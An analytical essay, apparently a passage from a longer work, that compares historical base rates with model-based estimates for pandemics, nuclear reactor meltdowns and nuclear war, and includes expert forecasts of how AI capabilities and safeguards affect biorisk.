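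Corral accepts that there are theoretical reasons to expect a power law. If each infected person infects one other on average, a simple model of transmission produces a power law with an α of one half. Large epidemics may stay near that rate of transmission, because people take more precautions as deaths rise, until the epidemic stops growing. The two curves differ most for epidemics larger than any on record, so the dispute matters less for estimating the chance of a pandemic as large as the one in 1918, which is within the range of the data.

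### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the ancient and medieval records by starting in 1600. They also measured epidemics differently, by their intensity:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population)

The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. In today's population, that would be about 45 million deaths a year. Ranking epidemics by intensity instead of total deaths changes which ones count as severe. The third plague pandemic is the fifth deadliest on Cirillo and Taleb's list, with 18.5 million deaths, but it lasted for more than a century, so its intensity was about a fortieth of the 1918 influenza's.

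Marani and colleagues then studied separately how intense epidemics become and how often they start. To study intensity, they used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because they wanted epidemics that vaccines and effective treatments had not cut short. A single curve, of the same type that Cirillo and Taleb used, fitted the intensities well, with an α of 0.71. They therefore assumed that the distribution of intensity had stayed the same for four centuries and was the same for plague, cholera and influenza. By their curve, a new epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being as intense as the 1918 influenza pandemic.

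The number of epidemics starting each year was far from constant, varying ninefold over the period. If n epidemics start in a year and each has a chance H of reaching some intensity, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − H)^n

Marani and colleagues averaged the rate of new epidemics over 20-year periods. The annual chance of an epidemic as intense as 1918 ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%. It was 0.55% around 1918, when there were about three new epidemics every two years, and 0.11% between 2000 and 2019, when there was about one every three years. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 0.43%, nearly four times their estimate for 2000 to 2019.

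If the annual chance p stays the same, the chance over N years is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Over 100 years, 0.11% a year becomes 10%, and 0.89% a year becomes 59%.

Marani and colleagues originally put the chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime at 38%. In March 2023 they corrected an error in their code, which lowered the figure to 17%, though a summary box in the corrected article still gives 38%. Both figures are for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, on the assumption that restrictions had prevented seven-eighths of the deaths. The corrected annual chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 523, which gives 1 − (1 − 1/523)^100 = 17% over a lifetime of 100 years. A pandemic as intense as COVID-19 was, judging by reported deaths, has an annual chance of 1 in 129, or 54% over 100 years.

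Marani and colleagues add that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge. That would raise the 17% to 44%.

### A simulation of next year

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) built a mechanism-based model for *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a paper published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Most of them worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Each simulation starts with a virus passing from an animal to a person somewhere in the world. The model randomly draws the virus's properties, such as how easily it spreads and what share of patients it kills, and follows infected people as they travel. Governments detect the outbreak after a delay and impose restrictions, and vaccines arrive later. The team simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year for respiratory viruses (pandemic influenza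 and new coronaviruses).

Two of their examples show how sensitive the outcome is to the assumptions. In the first, the virus kills 1.7% of patients, and after restrictions each infected person infects 0.99 others on average. About 690 million people catch it and 12 million die. In the second, the virus kills 4.5% of patients, and after restrictions each infected person still infects 1.05 others on average. In that scenario, 1.8 billion people catch it and 83 million die. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how soon anyone detects the outbreak.

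Across all the simulations, the annual chance of a respiratory pandemic was 6.3% for at least a million deaths, 4.2% for at least 10 million and 0.6% for at least 100 million. The average was 2.5 million deaths a year, though most years had hardly any. The 1.4% of simulated events that each killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68% of all deaths. For influenza alone, the average was 1.6 million deaths a year. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) had earlier estimated 720,000.

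Madhav and colleagues based the time between simulated influenza pandemics on the historical record, allowing gaps of 5 to 135 years. Their model combines an inside view of how large a pandemic becomes with an outside view of how often one starts.

They also estimate that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting each year. This is lower than the 4.2% for at least 10 million deaths because the two estimates count deaths differently. The 2–3% refers to reported deaths, of which COVID-19 had 6.5 million by the end of 2022, while the 4.2% refers to all deaths that the virus directly causes. Madhav and colleagues think COVID-19 directly caused 11 to 12 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

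The table compares their results with those of Marani and colleagues. It shows annual chances, with the chance over 100 years in brackets. Three figures are approximate because they were read off the published curves and tables.

| Pandemic at least as severe as | Marani and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, scaled to today's population | 0.11% (11%) | about 0.35% (30%) |
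| COVID-19, by reported deaths | 0.8% (54%) | 2–3% (87–95%) |
| COVID-19, by all direct deaths | about 0.45% (36%) | about 4% (98%) |

The two studies differ by a factor of about three in the first two rows and nine in the last. The gap is surprising because Marani and colleagues included every kind of infectious disease, whereas Madhav and colleagues simulated only respiratory viruses here. A ninefold difference is unlikely to be explained by the fact that one study measures intensity and the other total deaths.

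### Medicine, travel and animals

The studies make different assumptions about what has changed. Cirillo and Taleb put medieval plagues and modern outbreaks in one class, without adjusting for medicine or travel. Marani and colleagues let the number of new epidemics vary over time, which could reflect changes in contact with animals, but they estimate severity from epidemics that occurred before modern vaccines and mass air travel. Their estimate is too high if medicine now makes epidemics milder, and too low if faster travel makes them more intense. Madhav and colleagues explicitly model vaccines, restrictions and travel, but they hold the risk of animal viruses infecting people constant in future years, although they believe it is rising.

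*When models and reality clash* (2024), by the REPPARE research group at the University of Leeds, disputes that belief. It argues that laboratories have become much better at detecting outbreaks, so a rise in recorded outbreaks need not mean that more are happening, and that the simulation relies heavily on deaths from before antibiotics. Both objections are reasonable. The group is less persuasive when it objects that the average of 2.5 million deaths a year exceeds the toll of tuberculosis, at 1.3 million, because a few enormous pandemics can raise an average far above the toll of a normal year. Outsiders will find it hard to settle these questions because much of the simulation's code and data is proprietary.

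We can roughly check these estimates against the last 120 years. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the 1957 influenza killed 2 million people over two years in a world of 2.9 billion. That is 0.34 deaths per thousand people per year, about the same as COVID-19's 0.33 by reported deaths. Including 1918, at least three pandemics since 1900 have been that intense, a rate of about 2.5% a year. Madhav and colleagues cite lower death tolls for 1957, which would leave two pandemics and a rate of 1.7%. Both rates are closer to Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2–3% than to the 0.8% of Marani and colleagues, whose severity data stop before 1957.

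The same check gives less support to the 4.2% estimate for pandemics that kill at least 10 million people. At that rate, we would expect about five such respiratory pandemics in 120 years, but there were only two, in 1918 and 2019. If the estimate were right, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer, so the record doesn't rule it out, but it may well be too high.

### Epidemics that people cause

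None of these estimates is designed to cover an epidemic that begins with a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident. Madhav and colleagues excluded both because modelling them would require information about terrorist groups and laboratory safety. Natural epidemics are useful for predicting what would happen after a release, since an engineered virus would spread through the same cities and airports. But they are a poor guide to how often releases would happen, which depends on what people want to do and can do. Severity might also differ, because an attacker could choose a virus for the harm it does.

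A forecaster could instead use human-caused epidemics as the class, but it has few cases or none. If no such epidemic killed more than 100,000 people in the 80 years from 1945 to 2024, Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 1/82, or 1.2%. REPPARE notes that the origin of COVID-19 remains uncertain. A forecaster who believed it had escaped from a laboratory would count one case and get 2/82, or 2.4%.

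*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much lower figure. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts). It asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. For comparison, the simulation by Madhav and colleagues gives a 6.8% annual chance of a natural respiratory epidemic with more than 80,000 deaths.

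The experts also forecast what the risk would be if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities by early 2026. One ability was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the median forecast rose fivefold to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

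In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models closed and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and synthetic DNA companies would have to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This forecast assumes that the safeguards would work as intended across the major economies.

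*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a model of attacks by individuals acting alone, which combines historical cases, expert judgment and reference classes. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

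Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI to match the top virologists on a virology test until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The 0.3% baseline depended on that mistaken expectation. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, but at 1.5% if AI passes the test, can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The two figures are medians from different questions, so they need not fit together exactly. Even so, the experts' own conditional forecast implies that their estimate for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%.

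The 1.5% figure may be too high. A model that can answer questions about experiments may not enable a novice to carry them out, and the forecast that depended on non-experts making influenza is closer to the actual danger. The experts may also have assumed that a model able to pass the test so early would be more capable in other ways than o3 was. But they underestimated how quickly AI would pass the test, which is a reason to raise the 0.3%, though perhaps not all the way to 1.5%.

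## Reactor meltdown estimates from engineering models and from the operating record

Pandemic forecasters have centuries of outbreaks to count. The engineers who first calculated the chance of a reactor meltdown had no comparable record. In a meltdown, the uranium fuel in a reactor's core overheats and melts, and radioactive material may escape. Stopping the chain reaction is not enough to prevent one, because the fuel's radioactivity keeps producing heat, which the cooling system has to carry away. By the mid-1970s, American power reactors of the standard type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. (One reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year.)

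In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to calculate the risk instead. His team of 60 took three years, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. Some officials had wanted to use it to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the NRC's blog.

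### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its probability. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces its possible causes back to parts, such as pumps and valves, that have failure data.

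For example, a reactor's emergency systems need alternating current to run and direct current to control them. Losing either one disables the systems, so the engineer adds the probabilities of the two losses. If each is 0.001, the chance of losing emergency power is about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if both the electricity grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the engineer multiplies the probabilities of those two failures. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent.

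One of the more likely accidents in WASH-1400 began with a power cut. The team estimated that a plant would lose grid power 0.2 times a year, that the backup system for cooling the reactor would then fail with a probability of 0.00015, and that there was a 0.2 chance of the grid staying down for more than about an hour. The annual probability of the whole sequence was therefore

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or about 1 in 170,000

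The middle figure already allows for some dependence. With grid power available, the backup system's failure probability was only 0.00004, because its electric pumps could run without the diesel generators. Using that figure instead would have made the sequence look nearly four times less likely.

The team added up the sequences and estimated the chance of a meltdown per reactor-year at 6 in 100,000 for one common type of reactor and 3 in 100,000 for the other. The average was about 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, with an upper bound of 1 in 3,300. This average was fifty times the often-quoted one in a million, mainly because small leaks and power cuts contributed much more than large pipes bursting. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. They calculated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years, the same rate they calculated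 for a meteorite killing that many Americans.

The team also compared the meltdown estimate with experience. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, so the team reasoned that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 2,002 for that record, about ten times the model's figure of 1 in 20,000. For the 200 commercial reactor-years alone, it gives 1 in 202. The record was therefore compatible with the model, but could not show that the risk was as low as the model estimated.

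### The Lewis committee

After heavy criticism of WASH-1400, the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty by claiming to be accurate to within a factor of five, but they did not offer a range of their own. Data on many components were scarce, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others.

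The committee's harshest words were for the way the team handled failures with a common cause. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which help to stop the chain reaction. A single rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be 10⁻¹². If a shared cause disabled all three in 1% of the cases where one failed, it would be 10⁻⁶. The team did not know which was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

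√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the estimate. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure behind the estimate "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurd, yet including it had made the estimate a thousand times lower than the upper figure.

Other errors made the risk look too high. For instance, the team gave operators no credit for improvising, although operators had improvised during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which set the committee's findings beside those of the power industry's research institute, argued that the average risk in WASH-1400 was probably twelve times too high and at most four times too low. But it concluded that the error bars were too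 narrow by a factor of 13.

One committee member, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that anybody could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. I think this is the most important criticism, because a tree contains only the failures somebody thought of, and the chance that it omits an important one may be larger than the tiny probability it produces.

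In January 1979 the NRC (1979) accepted the committee's findings and announced that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, though it continued to use the trees to compare kinds of accident. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting both. The model had therefore been a good guide to the kind of accident to expect, whether or not its overall risk figure was accurate.

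### Three accidents or five reactors

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of meltdowns is 14,500/20,000, or about 0.7. If meltdowns are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−0.725) × 0.725^k / k!

The chances of zero, one and two meltdowns add up to 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance of three or more. There have been three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (in 1986) and Fukushima. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the total to five meltdowns, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.1%.

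The 0.1% figure overstates the evidence against the model because it treats Fukushima's three meltdowns as independent, when a single tsunami had disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Rose and Sweeting discuss the problem of accidents at the same site in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. Counting Fukushima once is better, but it slightly understates the evidence against the model, because if meltdowns come in clusters, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor implies fewer than 0.7 separate accidents.

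Some lists of meltdowns are longer. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count meltdowns whether or not radioactive material escaped from the plant, and include accidents at Chapelcross in Scotland and Saint-Laurent in France. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear accidents, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years.

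| What counts as a case | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| All core meltdowns, including small ones | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | less than one in a billion |

Whether WASH-1400 looks somewhat unlucky or badly wrong therefore depends on which meltdowns are counted. With three cases, the observed rate is about four times the estimate, which is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team claimed. With five cases, it is about seven times the estimate, which is outside that range. The list of 11 is a poor test because several of the reactors were early or gas-cooled designs that WASH-1400 did not cover, and some had melted before the team began work.

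Three accidents are also too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,650 per reactor-year, which just includes the model's figure. Ending the record at Fukushima makes the model look as bad as possible, because the record then stops right after an accident. Roughly 400 reactors ran from then until the end of 2025 without another meltdown, adding about 6,000 reactor-years. Including them raises the chance of three or more accidents under the model from 4% to about 8%.

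WASH-1400 did worse on severity. It estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident that would force people to leave 20 square miles, which meant about one in five meltdowns would be that severe. Chernobyl and Fukushima both forced people to leave much larger areas. At the estimated rate, the chance of two or more accidents of that size in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 1%.

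### Later estimates from the record

Researchers who rely on the record also disagree, partly about how much weight to give old accidents. In a 2014 study in Safety Science, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argued that the usual statistical methods wrongly assume that observations are independent. They used a moving average that gives recent years more weight, and found that Fukushima raised the chance of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. In a simple count, Fukushima raises the number of major accidents by half, from two to three.

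The difference arises because the moving average had been falling during the two quiet decades before 2011. Using a moving average avoids assuming that a reactor in 1970 was as safe as one in 2010, but it makes the estimate depend on very few events. The estimate rose tenfold after one accident in March 2011, although the reactors had not become ten times more dangerous, so the previous year's estimate was probably too low.

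Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, counted calendar years instead of reactor-years. They used the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with only Chernobyl and Fukushima rated 7. They estimated a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world in five randomly chosen years, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above. These are equivalent to about 3% and 20% a year, so the annual estimate varies about sevenfold depending on which accidents are counted.

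They also count by calendar year, which gives the 1960s, when there were few reactors, as much weight as the 2000s. Dividing the two level 7 accidents by 14,500 reactor-years instead, and applying that rate to the 441 reactors running in 2010, gives a five-year chance of 26%. The 14% estimate would be closer to the truth if each reactor had become safer about as fast as the number of reactors grew.

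In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) used a larger set of accidents and incidents and concluded that the risk of another major accident was much greater than the industry believed. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as large as Fukushima within 50 years, and a 50% chance of one at least as large as Three Mile Island within ten. These estimates, which they warned were very uncertain, are equivalent to about 1.4% and 6.7% a year.

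The gap between the record and the engineering models is much wider. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, contrast a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, based on past events, with 1 in a million from engineering models. With 400 reactors, the first rate implies a major accident every 25 years, and the second implies one every 2,500 years. Some of that gap may come from comparing different events, since engineers calculate the chance of a damaged core separately from the smaller chance of a large release. *General Conclusions* reports that the industry's safety assessments put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Three accidents by 2011 would have had a probability of 18% at the upper end of that range and about 0.05% at the lower end.

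### Whether old reactors are the right class for new ones

Engineers who defend the models reply that the operating record covers the wrong reactors, because a Soviet plant from the 1980s or a Japanese one from the 1970s is a poor guide to the safety of a modern design. Rasmussen's team had similarly warned readers not to apply their figure to the reactors of the year 2000, which they expected to be safer.

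The objection is convincing for Chernobyl. Its reactor used graphite and lacked the containment building of Western plants, while WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled designs. Before the accident, an engineer could have given these reasons for leaving it out. Without Chernobyl, two accidents remain. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of two or more is about 16%, or somewhat less if one also leaves out the years that Soviet reactors ran safely.

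Leaving out Fukushima is harder to justify. Its reactors used an American design closely related to one of the two that Rasmussen's team had examined, and before 2011 few engineers would have put Japan in a separate class. If Soviet and Japanese plants account for a quarter of all reactor-years, removing them leaves one accident where the model predicts 0.54. Under the model, the chance of at least one accident is then 42%. The model passes easily, but only because we removed an accident after learning about it.

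Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the model that had little to do with the plant's age. The earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami flooded the diesel generators, so the two failures had a common cause. A simple fault tree would have treated them as independent and multiplied their probabilities. WASH-1400 had judged that tidal waves were unlikely to affect the total risk, because designers had to allow for them. It put the chance of an earthquake causing a meltdown at about 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. It got that figure by again taking a midpoint between complete independence and complete dependence, the kind of averaging that the Lewis committee ridiculed.

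Modern designs address some of these problems. The AP1000, made by the American company Westinghouse, can cool its core for days without outside power or diesel generators. Westinghouse puts the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, and the French company Areva claimed 1 in 1.6 million for its EPR, according to WISE International. Raju (2016) found in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* that past accidents rule out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. This is strong evidence that the industry's methods have underestimated the risk, but weaker evidence about a design that removes the causes of earlier accidents.

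The new reactors' own record cannot settle the matter, since the EPRs and AP1000s have so far run for fewer than 100 reactor-years between them. Even 400 EPRs running for 60 years would provide only 24,000 reactor-years. The chance of no meltdown in that time is 98.5% if Areva's figure is right, and still 22% if the true risk is a hundred times higher.

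## The chance of nuclear war after eight decades without one

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Forecasters of nuclear war have therefore had no later attacks to check their models against, unlike engineers, who could eventually check their reactor models against three accidents. The 80 years from 1946 to 2025 passed without an attack, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/82 chance, or 1.2%, of one in the following year. The same assumptions give about a 20% chance of at least one in the following 20 years.

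A forecaster who counts 1945 as a year with an attack gets 2/83, or 2.4%. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives reasons for leaving it out. Nobody had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began, and only one country had them when it ended, so that country had no nuclear retaliation to fear. But the same reasons support starting the record later, once a second country had the bomb, or once both sides had large arsenals. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dates nuclear deterrence from 1955, by which time he estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads.

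| Record starts after | Reason | Full years without an attack, to 2025 | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Only nuclear attacks so far | 80 | 1.2% |
| 1949 | Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 76 | 1.3% |
| 1955 | Both sides have large arsenals | 70 | 1.4% |
| 1991 | Soviet Union dissolves | 34 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | 3 | 20% |

The first three dates give almost the same answer. The 20% in the last row has little to do with Ukraine, because Laplace's rule gives 20% after any three trials without an event. Counting months instead of years still gives 1.2% for the next 12 months.

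The assumption about the first trial matters more. With Davidson's formula, a forecaster who puts the chance in the first year at 1 in 100, instead of Laplace's 1 in 2, gets 1/180, or 0.6%, after 80 years without an attack. One who starts at 1 in 1,000 gets 0.09%. Eighty years are too few to bring these estimates close together. The chance of 80 years without an attack is 45% if the true risk is 1% a year and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. It is strong evidence against high rates, since any constant risk above 3.7% a year would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record.

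### Quiet years and crises

In these calculations, 1962 has the same risk as any other year. That October, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to war. Hellman thinks the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13% of that period. That would make the risk that month nearly 80 times the monthly average.

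An average rate of nuclear war overstates the risk in a calm year and greatly understates it in a month like October 1962. It also makes calm years look more informative than they are, because a year in which no leader considers using nuclear weapons is poor evidence about what leaders would do in a crisis. Eighty years without nuclear war might include only one serious test of that. Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. That is reasonable for a forecast covering several decades, but not for a government assessing the risk during a crisis.

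A forecaster could count crises instead of years. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was the only crisis of its kind in 66 years, and it did not lead to nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance that the next one will. At a rate of one crisis every 66 years, the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. This result depends heavily on counting only one crisis.

Near misses are a larger class. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War. The other 59 ended without a nuclear attack, so the rule gives a 1/61 chance that the next incident will lead to one. With 59 incidents in about 72 years, the annual chance is 1.3%, almost the same as the rule gives for 72 quiet years. The results are close because adding incidents to the list raises their estimated frequency but lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leads to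 war, and the two effects nearly cancel. Counting near misses therefore barely changes the estimate unless someone also judges how close each one came to nuclear war.

The broadest class is all wars between states. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 of them from 1823 to 2003. They began 1.91 years apart on average, and each killed between 1,000 and 16.6 million people in battle. Two were world wars, a rate of 1.1% a year. This class usefully includes wars that grew out of control, but in most of them neither side could have used nuclear weapons.

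The four classes all give between 0.5% and 1.3% a year. Much of this similarity comes from arithmetic, since a class with few or no events in roughly a century will usually give something near 1%. The estimates also concern different events. A nuclear attack could destroy one military base, while a world war could kill tens of millions of people without any use of nuclear weapons.

### From a crisis over Cuba to full-scale war

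Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, tried to get more out of the record by breaking the path to war into steps. His paper "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence" appeared in 2008, and he explains its reasoning in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He considered only crises involving Cuba and estimated

annual chance of full-scale war = rate of triggering events × chance of a crisis × chance of nuclear use × chance of full-scale war

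Hellman counted three triggering events in 50 years, or 6% a year. They were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, which contributed to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. One of the three led to a crisis, so he put the chance of the second step, from triggering event to crisis, at one in three.

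The last two steps had never happened, so he relied on judgment. President Kennedy had put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%. Hellman used a range of 10% to 50%. He gave little weight to Bundy's figure because American leaders had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had paid little attention to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. He used the same range for the chance that a first nuclear strike would lead to full-scale war:

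low estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year

high estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 50% × 50% = 0.5% a year

The chance of full-scale nuclear war over a 78-year lifetime is 1.5% by the low estimate and about one in three by the high one.

Together, the first two steps show only that there was one crisis in 50 years, since there were three triggers and a third of them led to a crisis. If Hellman had found two more triggers that did not lead to a crisis, the result would have been the same. He later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer estimates leave less room for error and unconscious bias. Baum and colleagues also thought he should have used ranges for these steps, since there could easily have been one trigger or five. The answer depends mostly on the other two steps, which have no historical data behind them. Using Bundy's 1% for the third step would reduce the low estimate tenfold, to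 0.002%.

In a 2008 statement, Hellman called his range a lower bound because crises elsewhere could also lead to war. That is true only if the probabilities he did include are not too high. He also compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one in a million chance of a catastrophe per year. The industry claimed that kind of figure for modern plants, but Chernobyl and Fukushima imply a much higher rate of two accidents in 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the same danger would correspond to between one and 36 plants. A comparison between two risks can therefore depend heavily on an engineering estimate that the record contradicts, although correcting the estimate does not make nuclear war any less likely.

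Hellman's more recent estimate is about 1% a year, within a factor of three. He argues that 10% is too high, given 66 years without a nuclear war. He thinks 0.1% is too low because 1,000 years would include roughly 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. But a risk of 0.1% a year implies a 63% chance of at least one war in 1,000 years, so this argument doesn't rule out 0.1%.

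His 1% a year is also hard to explain by major crises alone. If one occurs every 66 years, each would need about a two in three chance of ending in nuclear war, which is above Kennedy's highest figure. Kennedy's odds imply a chance of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, if he meant nuclear war, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. Their estimates thus differ by a factor of 33 to 50, although both men attended the same meetings and helped manage the crisis.

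### False alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in what it thinks is retaliation. They used a fault tree, the kind of diagram Rasmussen's team had used for reactors.

The United States handles a missile alarm in up to three stages. When one sensor system reports a possible missile, officers hold a conference to investigate. If a second system, such as radar, seems to confirm a satellite warning, they hold another conference to assess the threat. If they are still confident that an attack is under way, a third conference brings in the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-stage conferences a year, and either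 zero or two second-stage conferences. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage. The only known Russian alarm to get that far came in 1995, when the early-warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket and Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

Barrett and colleagues therefore had to estimate the chances of steps that had never led to the next one. If something has happened zero times in n opportunities, and every probability was equally likely at the start, the distribution for its probability p is

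f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. Leaders are known to have considered a launch after a false alarm only once, so the formula gives an average chance of one in three that they would go ahead. The model is based on mechanisms, but one of its most important inputs is a base rate from a class with a single member. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at producing ranges than best estimates, and that some of their inputs are probably too high.

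The model treats crises separately. Its most likely rate is one crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, during which a warning from one type of sensor could be enough to justify a launch. The average annual chance of war from a false alarm is 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although they take up less than 0.2% of the time under the model's assumptions.

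The upper end of the range, 7% a year, is implausible as a constant rate, because it would imply a chance of under 3% of getting through the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 without such a war. The lower end is 350 times smaller and is consistent with the absence of such a war. Barrett and colleagues used false-alarm data that were already 30 years old, because the American military had stopped publishing the figures.

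Their model is more useful for comparing precautions, which a count of years without nuclear war cannot do. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the model's median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

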